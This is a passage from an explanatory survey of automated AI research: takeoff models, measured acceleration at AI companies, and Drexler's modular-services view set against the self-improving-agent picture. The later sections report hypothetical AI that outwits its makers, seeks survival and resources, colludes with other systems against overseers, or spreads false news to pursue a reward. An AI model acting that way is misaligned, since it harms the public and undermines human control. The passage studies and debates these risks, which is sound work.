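If λkc − β is 0.2 and δ is −0.3, algorithms improve at an accelerating rate while the growth of broad capability slows. That could happen if models already had enough data to become excellent at algorithms research but lacked the data to learn other kinds of work.

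In practice, the distinction would be less clear. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest progress in work that is easy to check, including much of programming and mathematics. They think an acceleration limited to such work is more likely in the near term than a general one. Narrow progress could also spread. An AI working only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help almost everywhere.

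### The case for a fast takeoff

A takeoff is a period in which AI capability rises very quickly. In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in detail that one could happen. They consider a company whose AI systems do all of its research. Better software lets the company run more AI researchers, or better ones, on the same chips, so research effort grows without hiring or new hardware. Eth and Davidson compare past gains in software with the growth in effort behind them, and conclude that the returns to research effort may be high enough for progress to keep accelerating, even with compute fixed.

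In Cunningham and colleagues' model, if doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce and labour is the only input that matters, then k × c is 1 and the loop strength equals the return to research. They estimate that return at about 1, so full automation would put AI right at the threshold. If labour counts only to the power 0.55, as in Greenblatt's formula, the loop strength falls to about 0.55. To bring it back to 1, each doubling of efficiency would have to equal about 1.8 doublings of labour. That is possible if better algorithms make each AI researcher more able as well as cheaper to run.

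Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, assumes that full automation would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Davidson and Houlden think AI would then probably make at least three years of progress in one year. For ten years of progress in one, software would also need room to become more than ten billion times as efficient, and returns would have to stay high until it was close to that limit. They consider this plausible but unlikely. Thirty years of progress in one would probably require a completely new approach to AI.

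One objection is that past returns to research effort are hard to measure. The Transformer depends on residual connections, but a count of language researchers leaves out the people who invented them for image networks. If the data omit some of the effort, the measured growth in effort may be wrong, and so may the estimated return.

A more serious objection is that researchers achieved those returns while training compute was also growing fast. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how gains from algorithms can depend on compute with an extreme formula, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds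 nothing. Under this formula, an automated laboratory with fixed compute would soon stop benefiting from better algorithms.

Their reply is that researchers may have developed algorithms for large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. A company that could not get more chips would look for algorithms that made better use of the ones it had, as university laboratories already do. Past data can't show how well that would work, because no leading company has had to try it for long.

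### The case for a slow takeoff

Those who expect a slow takeoff can point to other technologies, where ideas have nearly always become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues say that studies of software and AI algorithms show the same pattern when they leave out the feedback from better AI. The usual reply is that this feedback is what would be new. Better seeds never helped farmers breed the next seeds faster, so Bloom's industries are a good guide to β but provide no evidence about k or c.

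Data could also hold progress back. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of what looks like algorithmic progress is really better training data. Filtering web text more carefully may give a boost only once. But companies now put much of their effort into making tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI can help with that. At a workshop in 2025, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new RL environments, far more than one person could have built.

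Compute is harder to replace. Besides the limits on experiments, companies may run short of power or money, or spend so much on chips that the economy can't support further growth. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. However, more capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This economic loop adds to the research loop and could bring their combined strength above 1 even if better algorithms alone would not. But factories and power stations take time to build, so Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loop to work more slowly.

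These arguments allow very different forecasts. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) whether effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster at 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. These forecasts are compatible, since a system could build its successor without making progress three times as fast.

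### Disagreements at the CSET workshop

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together researchers from AI companies, government, universities and other groups to discuss the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views mostly fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to AI far beyond human ability, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important things. The two camps often misunderstood each other because they pictured automation proceeding differently.

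Toner and colleagues describe four such scenarios. In the first, AI takes over a growing share of the research, no bottleneck holds it back for long, and productivity rises tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. In the second, AI also takes over the work, but the discoveries are too small to keep the process going. Cunningham's model predicts this outcome when automation is complete and s is still below 1.

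The third picture is Amdahl's law, where the tasks that AI can't do limit how fast research progresses. The fourth, called the expanding pie, is less familiar. Whenever AI takes over a task, researchers find that further progress depends on some new kind of work that AI can't yet do. Progress may then be very fast but still depend on people. A company's staff would look equally busy in both cases, so its headcount is a poor sign of how fast its research is progressing.

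The participants also disagreed about what would happen outside AI companies. Some thought it obvious that an AI able to do AI research would soon be good at most other things. Others expected it to need costly new data for each field. Toner and colleagues trace much of this dispute to uncertainty about how many examples future systems will need to learn a new task, and how far simulations can replace slow real-world trials. If the systems need many examples and real trials, there could be a delay before automated research affects the wider world, which would give governments time to respond.

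More evidence may not settle the disagreement, because each side can explain away results that seem to favour the other. When models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard, one side blamed a lack of general intelligence and the other blamed poor software tools that someone would soon fix. When AI automates another research task, one side sees the feedback loop getting stronger, while the other says that the task was unusually easy to define and check and that the remaining ones won't be. Still, the participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments and companies should prepare for one.

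Measuring k as models improve would still help, because the two camps should expect different values. Each new point on the capabilities index should add less to research productivity than the last if the easy tasks are running out, and more if bottlenecks keep disappearing. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the figures needed to check this, including how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI models, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on how much of the companies' research spending goes on running AI models.

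## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

Cunningham and colleagues asked AI companies for figures that would show how much better AI speeds up AI research. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR see many of its internal figures. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the increase. Google DeepMind studied its own progress and found no significant speed-up. The two companies measure progress differently, and Anthropic has kept most of METR's strongest evidence secret.

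### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly for data analysis.

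METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate relies partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw these models' benchmark scores but did not try the models itself. With public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise followed their old trend. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models rule out that reading and raised the estimate to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic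 document.

The confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for the choice of method. When METR analysed the data in other ways, it got estimates from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR offers two explanations: Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

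The index also includes only tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on researchers' messier work may have been slower. Anthropic's models are getting close to full marks on many of the benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.

A doubled rate doesn't show that AI progress has become self-sustaining. In the growth model, a loop strength of 0.5 is enough to double long-run growth, but growth speeds up without outside help only when the strength is above 1. METR compared the average rates of two periods, so its headline figure doesn't show whether the rate is still climbing. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as shortages of compute or data, and found none holding Anthropic back.

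### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's account. METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because the details could help other AI developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the matter either. The METR team did not entirely agree on what the evidence showed.

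A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full version. White said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made those conclusions hard for others to verify.

METR also disclosed pressures on its independence. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

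METR published a second document the same day, about the risk report Anthropic had released in August. In the public version of that report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

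The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

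### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

A month later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave an account that fits that finding. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the best available at the time, and outside estimates had usually been too high. But both people and AI can discover better algorithms, so Kaplan's account doesn't show how much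 of the progress came from AI.

METR believes AI can't yet make major advances in the key parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right about the 80 per cent, most of the effect must come from AI helping people work faster.

Cotra estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. If better algorithms normally supply between half and two-thirds of progress, and training compute supplies the rest and keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and if labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's guess for the present is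 about 10 times. Anthropic staff have informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

A tenfold speedup is very large. It means a researcher gets ten days of work done in one, including the reading, thinking and talking. A company with ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that AI deserves as much credit as METR gives it. METR ruled out training compute as an explanation, but Anthropic also needs compute for experiments, and it would have had good reason to use more as its researchers sped up.

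Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which research effort is L^0.55 × E^0.45. If AI doubles what researchers get done, L, while experimental compute, E, stays the same, research effort rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 46 per cent. An extra GPU also becomes worth 46 per cent more, because there are more ideas to test. If GPUs still cost the same, Anthropic should keep adding them until experimental compute has also doubled. Research effort will then have doubled too, with labour contributing 55 per cent of the growth on a logarithmic scale and compute 45 per cent. Applying that split to METR's 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to experimental compute.

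AI's share of the acceleration depends on how easily Anthropic could get the extra compute. GPUs are scarce, and the company may have had to take them from training runs or paying customers. If experimental compute grew by only 20 per cent while labour doubled, labour would account for 82 per cent of the growth in effort, and AI's share of the acceleration would be about 66 per cent.

Anthropic's accounts don't show whether growth in experimental compute explains the acceleration. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. But these totals are not limited to experiments, and steady growth in spending, however fast, explains steady progress better than acceleration. To explain acceleration, experimental compute would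 have to be growing faster than it used to. Kaplan does call compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which suggests that Anthropic would at least want more of it.

One could object that the additional compute is itself an effect of AI, because Anthropic would not have needed it if its researchers had not become more productive. On that view, METR and Tadepalli describe the same events but differ on how much of the speed-up they attribute to AI and how much to compute. Even so, if Tadepalli is right, better AI alone would have produced a much smaller speed-up, and a law limiting compute for research would slow Anthropic down considerably.

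Tadepalli's argument would also lower Cotra's figure, because the squaring step assumes that experimental compute stays on its old path. If compute had grown in proportion to labour, researchers would need to be only two to three times as productive, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI was writing most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and more organisational investment.

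Both companies could be right, since Anthropic may have got further with automation. But the gap between them may also be smaller than it looks, because METR's lowest estimate for Anthropic, 1.1, would be hard to tell apart from a steady rate. Google DeepMind assessed itself, whereas METR assessed Anthropic and controlled its own methods and conclusions, although it could not publish all its evidence.

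A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a leader at Google DeepMind, appeared to give a different account. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). He was using the phrase in its loose sense, to mean AI that helps build its successors.

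That doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to keep its old pace, and AI could be supplying the extra effort. AI would then be a major factor in every new model while the index kept rising in a straight line. Progress may also have sped up between October and the end of November, but a few weeks is too short to tell.

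### OpenAI's pretraining record

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, covers a single stage of training, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It shows how the loss of OpenAI's base models on the company's own code has fallen over the years. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text.

METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Under standard scaling laws, the decline should instead slow unless compute grows ever faster, because each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before.

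There is no agreed way to convert loss into useful ability, and predicting OpenAI's code is one narrow test, so a loss that falls seven times as fast doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. The curve also can't show whether the drop came from larger training runs, better data or better algorithms, or whether AI helped with any of these. OpenAI wrote mainly about the future, saying that AI might conceivably produce an avalanche of pretraining advances as early as 2027.

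The record adds something to METR's work at Anthropic because it comes from a different company and doesn't depend on the benchmarks in AECI. Neither saturated tests nor an undervalued older Claude model can therefore explain it.

### Lines of code

Companies more often publish figures on how much they use AI. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic adds to its software, and that a typical engineer now adds eight times as much code as before. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

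According to Google DeepMind's report, AI also writes most of that company's production code, but the company's index stayed on its earlier trend. The share of code written by AI is therefore a poor measure of pace.

The amount of code is more informative than the share, if one is careful. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, tried to convert Anthropic's eightfold increase into a gain in research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, a researcher's output rises by

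U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that used to go on coding. With M at 8 and β at 0.5, U is about 2.8.

Kwa found that the answer hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as planning experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well it can. It is low when researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions, and high when one can replace the other.

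| σ | Speed-up in coding needed for 8 times the code | Time now spent coding | Gain in researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

In the first row, researchers spend little time coding because other work is the bottleneck. They could have produced eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast, which also frees a lot of time for other work. In the last row, researchers code nearly all day, so a much smaller speed-up explains the same amount of code. The differences in coding time and coding speed-up almost cancel each other out.

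These results hold only if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per finished task. Correcting for the extra lines lowers the gain to about 2 if AI also speeds up routine code more than important code. Researchers also use AI to write code they wouldn't have written by hand, such as a tool that diagrams a project's tasks, and some may do so partly for fun. Kwa settles on a gain of about 2.5.

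In Greenblatt's formula, even a 2.8-fold increase in what researchers produce would multiply overall research effort by only about 1.8 (2.8^0.55), and doubling it would take an increase of about 3.5-fold. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace of progress. It is harder to reconcile with a doubling by October, unless researchers sped up a great deal in between or experimental compute also grew.

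### Asking the staff

Staff can estimate how much AI speeds up all of their work, including the parts that don't involve code, but they are not good at it. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Those developers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff, which explains part of the error.

Anthropic has relied on such judgements in its risk reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was too small, the answers were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

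The fourfold productivity gain that Cunningham and colleagues used in their estimate came from a later survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes the survey as mostly capturing "vibes", with no clear link to any particular notion of productivity. An engineer who answers "four times" might mean writing code faster, finishing more tasks of any kind, or getting four times as much valuable research done.

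An experiment can avoid the problem. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave every participant the same job, making a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. It randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 for eight hours of their own working time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

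This result is better evidence than a survey, because nobody had to guess how long the work would have taken otherwise. However, the task had a clear score, and agents do best on such tasks. The result also compares two AI models, so it does not show how much faster people are with AI than without it. Similar trials on less well-defined tasks would be more useful, because Cotra's argument depends on a large speed-up in all of a researcher's work.

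### Milestones and other company figures

Anthropic's results show that Claude has become much more capable at some single tasks. In a test of making training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 achieved about three times the original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Claude's success rate on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent. How much this speeds up research depends on how often researchers need such work and what else they are waiting for.

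Milestones also can't show on their own that research is accelerating. OpenAI could have built its automated research intern without speeding up its research, if the intern's experiments wait in the same queue for GPUs as everyone else's, or if checking the intern's work takes as long as doing it. A milestone marks a level of ability at one date, but measuring acceleration requires at least three measurements over time.

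Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies track how much of their AI research and development is done by AI, how they allocate compute, and how well people oversee their AI agents. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's data and found that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027.

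The share of research led by AI measures automation better than the share of code written by AI, because it includes decisions about what to try. It doesn't measure speed, though, since even a fully automated laboratory could be slowing down. The figures on compute allocation could be more useful for measuring speed. If Anthropic published how much compute went to experiments each quarter, others could test Tadepalli's argument directly.

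### The part played by reinforcement learning

RL could contribute to these gains directly, by raising a new model's scores, and indirectly, by producing better agents that help people develop the next model. Very little public evidence separates these effects from each other or from those of other changes.

METR probably saw some of the relevant data. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR says the material Anthropic provided included metrics on pretraining and RL and the training compute used in each. But as Bot Mutiny notes, METR published no figures for the acceleration in individual stages of training, so outsiders can't tell whether RL improved faster than pretraining.

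Public benchmarks give a rough indication of acceleration. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best explanation was that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started with a jump in performance and have since improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Companies train reasoning models with much more RL than earlier models, but they also began using more computing power for each answer at around the same time, so the effect of RL alone is unknown.

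Salvaggio gives RL more of the credit and is therefore sceptical about what higher benchmark scores show. Benchmarks mostly consist of the kind of problem that RL with verifiable rewards trains models to solve. A company that does more RL should therefore score higher, especially in coding and mathematics, but its models may not get better at the parts of research that nobody can check automatically. METR's restriction to well-specified tasks is consistent with this, as are the rejected papers by Kirgis's agents.

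OpenAI's pretraining record is evidence that RL on checkable problems can't be the whole explanation. Pretraining comes before RL, so RL can't have lowered the pretraining loss directly. It may still have helped indirectly, if agents trained with RL ran some of the experiments behind the improvement.

A company could measure that indirect effect by adapting METR's fixed-task experiment. It would train two versions of the same model, one with much less RL, and randomly assign its researchers to work with one or the other.

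## The argument that automated research produces modular systems

The growth model depends on how much AI adds to research effort, regardless of whether the help comes from one general system or thousands of specialised ones, so it can't be used to predict which kind automated research will produce. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for earlier work on nanotechnology, has made the most detailed case for specialised systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argues that AI research consists of many distinct tasks, and that automating them could improve AI very quickly without any system improving itself. The products would be AI services, each built for a particular kind of task. Critics have mostly questioned whether such services could compete with a single general system.

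### The self-improving agent

Drexler was responding to a picture of the future that grew out of Good's 1965 paper. Good had added the condition that the ultraintelligent machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014), worked out what might happen if it wasn't.

They picture recursive improvement as a single system redesigning itself. Its other abilities grow too, until it can outwit the people who built it. Writers on the subject call this system an AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent, where "agent" means a system that pursues long-term goals in the world, not just a language model with tools.

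Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a very intelligent system need not have good goals. Many different goals also lead to the same intermediate goals, such as surviving, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. Drexler recalls an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine built to play the best possible game of chess turns everything it can reach into chess computers.

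Drexler thinks this reasoning applies only to goals with no limit in time or scope. A translation program's task ends once it has translated the sentence. A more intelligent program would translate better, but planning to seize a data centre would only take time and computing away from the translation.

### Automating research one task at a time

AI research includes devising training methods, building benchmarks, searching for network layouts and designing chips. None of these tasks requires a system that is good at everything. Drexler reasons that if advances in AI gradually automate human tasks in general, they will also automate these. This is a strong assumption, but anyone who expects a superintelligent agent has already accepted it, because such an agent would have to do the same tasks.

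Drexler's early examples include Bello's optimisers and NASNet's cells, both of which had been found using RL by 2019. He acknowledges that people still defined the search spaces, and he expected basic innovations to depend on human insight for some time. But a program that quickly tests people's ideas still speeds up research, including research on further automation.

Suppose a search program finds a better optimiser, engineers use the optimiser to train a better coding model, and the coding model writes a faster search program. Each tool stays the same until its developers replace it, but the collection keeps improving. Drexler expects people to move gradually from building the technology to describing what they want and judging the results.

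A self-improving agent would need all the abilities of a collection of AI development tools, and developers would also have to combine them in one system that runs itself. Drexler argues that this makes the agent harder to build than the tools, so the tools should come first. A system able to redesign itself would also be good at AI development in general, and its developers could use it for their ordinary research, where they could see what it was doing.

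This is a good argument that rapid progress doesn't require a self-improving agent, but it doesn't show that nobody will build one. Drexler thinks people probably will, unless someone actively prevents it.

### Services that create services

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. A fixed list of services would always have gaps, but one of the services can be developing new ones. When a user asks for something new, some systems would work out what the user wants, while others would propose designs, build and test the new system, and monitor it in use.

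Drexler calls the whole collection comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In the slides for a January 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he says that "comprehensive" plays the same role in CAIS as "general" does in AGI. The collection is general because it can extend itself to any task, although no single part can do everything.

A service can use extensive knowledge to perform a narrow task. A program that translates engineering manuals works better if it has knowledge of engineering, but it only returns a text. Other services act in the world, such as a self-driving car, which plans and makes decisions only to reach the destination its passenger chose. Drexler's services therefore include limited agents, which have no open-ended goals and cannot redesign themselves.

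AI systems also don't have to learn while they work. People learn by doing, but AI developers usually train a system and then release a fixed version. Drexler's example is Tesla, which was making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware and pooling their driving experience. If a single car would meet a particular dangerous situation once in a hundred years, 100,000 cars would meet it about three times a day, so cars that learned only from their own driving could not compete.

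This is a strong reason to separate development from use. It doesn't favour specialised systems, though, because a company could pool data in the same way to train one enormous general model.

### From structured research to structured products

Drexler bases his case for specialised parts on engineering practice. Engineers build complicated products from components that they can design, test and reuse separately. A self-driving car that takes spoken instructions needs vision, planning, speech recognition and some way to work out what the passenger meant. Its makers can improve the speech recogniser without changing the vision system, then use the improved recogniser in another product.

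Drexler thinks AI systems are modular from the beginning, because developers start with components and combine them into systems with broader abilities. People who doubt that AI will be modular often start by imagining a single general system and asking how anyone would divide it up, which he thinks reverses the order of development.

RL can train one network to go straight from raw input to action, with no separate parts for engineers to test. Drexler agrees that such training tends to produce black boxes, but he expects developers to use it mainly for components, which would keep the larger system modular. For example, a driving system trained only on roads will rarely encounter a child running after a ball, which is common in playgrounds. A separate model of human behaviour, trained in many settings, could supply that knowledge to the car and to other products.

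An organised research process doesn't always produce a modular system. Separate tools and teams contributed to NASNet, but the finished network was trained as a whole, and its cells don't have separate jobs that an engineer could test one at a time. The whole network could, however, be used as one component of an object detection system.

Drexler's theory allows a component to be opaque inside so long as people know what it is for, what information it receives and what it can affect. How much each component does therefore matters a great deal. A single component that can plan, write, program and do research has most of the abilities that people feared in an AGI agent, even if the system still looks modular on a diagram.

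### Three levels of reinforcement learning

Drexler distinguishes between the developers, the RL system that does the training, and the agent it produces. He argues that people who worry about AGI agents often confuse the three by describing RL as a way of making systems that want reward. Zoph and Le's architecture search illustrates the distinction.

| Level | What it does | Example | What counts as success |
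|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Choose and improve training methods | Zoph and Le | Good results and promising ideas |
| RL system | Runs the agent, records rewards and updates it | The program that applied REINFORCE | A better agent |
| Trained agent | Performs the task | The controller that wrote network layouts | Accurate networks |

The RL system assigns rewards but receives none itself. Running an agent to score it is simply a step that training requires. The agent doesn't need information about the reward either. In the update for the two digit recognisers, the reward changes the policy's weights but is not one of its inputs. Zoph and Le's controller took only its own earlier choices as input, and once trained, it could keep generating layouts without any reward.

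Drexler also denies that reward measures how much an outcome is worth to an agent. When researchers train one agent on several Atari games, they can't just add up the scores, because a point in one game may be much harder to earn than a point in another. They have to keep adjusting the rewards so that the agent learns from every game. Researchers also reward intermediate steps that have no value in themselves. Zhou's team, for example, gave partial credit for a valid contest entry.

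Even the algorithms have improved through developers' research rather than through reward. Developers keep, change or drop a training method according to how well it works and how promising it looks, and the agent that collected the rewards has no part in developing the next algorithm.

This is a fair description of most RL in 2019, but exceptions already existed. The networks in *RL²* and *Learning to reinforcement learn* used their last reward to choose better actions, even after training ended. So RL had already produced policies that seek reward, at least within one trial. Drexler cites both papers, but only as evidence that an RL system can produce things other than ordinary agents.

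A policy that never sees a reward could still come to pursue a goal other than reward. RL strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, and one way to score well on a long task is to make plans and stick to them. The three levels show that reward need not be the agent's goal, but they don't rule out other goals.

Drexler acknowledges that RL can be dangerous. He imagines an RL system with internet access and the objective of increasing the balance of certain bank accounts. It might bet against a company's shares and then spread false news about the company, or crash a power grid. The levels help people control such a system only if its developers keep them separate.

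### Speed and control

Drexler's argument is compatible with fast progress. He calls automated research and development the most direct path to an intelligence explosion and sees no obvious limit to its pace. He worries that people who find self-improving agents far-fetched have become complacent, because they assume nothing dramatic can happen without them. Accidents, crime, new weapons and economic disruption could all come sooner than they expect.

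Drexler therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky and Bostrom mostly about structure and control. In their picture, the ability to improve AI ends up inside one system, and people have to get that system's goals right. Drexler instead describes an ability spread across many tools, with people deciding what to build with them. He accepts that fast progress might still result in very few people controlling AI.

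Drexler argues that people can go fast and stay in control by treating basic research and applications differently. Basic research can run quickly with little supervision, because a better optimiser has no effect on the outside world until someone uses it to make something. Applications need much more human guidance, but developers have to find out what their customers want in any case.

Separate systems can also check each other. One might propose a design, another might look for flaws in it, and a third might predict whether people would approve. Bostrom and others have worried that very intelligent systems would cooperate against their makers. Drexler replies that developers can make this difficult by using different systems with different tasks, and by keeping some of them fixed, since a system that can't change its behaviour can't agree to cooperate.

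### Branwen on tools and agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems with more freedom to act will outcompete those with less. Branwen mainly argues against Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which finds the best route and leaves the driving to a person.

Branwen's case is partly economic. By Amdahl's law, a slow human supervisor limits the speed of a whole trading system, so a firm that removes the supervisor gains a large advantage. Supervisors may also stop being useful. When people and computers first played chess as teams, the people chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Branwen, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including misclicks.

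The other part of the argument is that systems learn better when they can choose what to do. A network can decide which part of an image to examine, which examples to learn from and how long to work on a hard problem. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned to play like a professional by predicting moves in human games, and became superhuman only by playing against itself. Branwen points out that a system that can act can also choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, so with enough training it should never do worse than a tool.

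Branwen and Drexler cite many of the same architecture searches to support opposite conclusions. The searches fit Drexler's account better. Zoph and Le's controller made many choices, but they were all about network layouts, and engineers could discard the controller afterwards. Most of Branwen's examples are of this kind, and a specialised service could make the same choices. The examples show that systems that make decisions tend to outperform others, but these systems don't need open-ended goals to do so.

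Drexler has a weaker answer to the economic argument. He agrees that AI will take over decisions where speed is critical, but thinks people will keep the strategic ones, which allow more time and where quality matters more. He argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, and that the people in charge will not want to give up their authority. Generals and chief executives may keep these decisions for a while. But if the machine's first choice is nearly always best, competitors will notice that a person who sometimes overrules it makes the results worse, as in chess.

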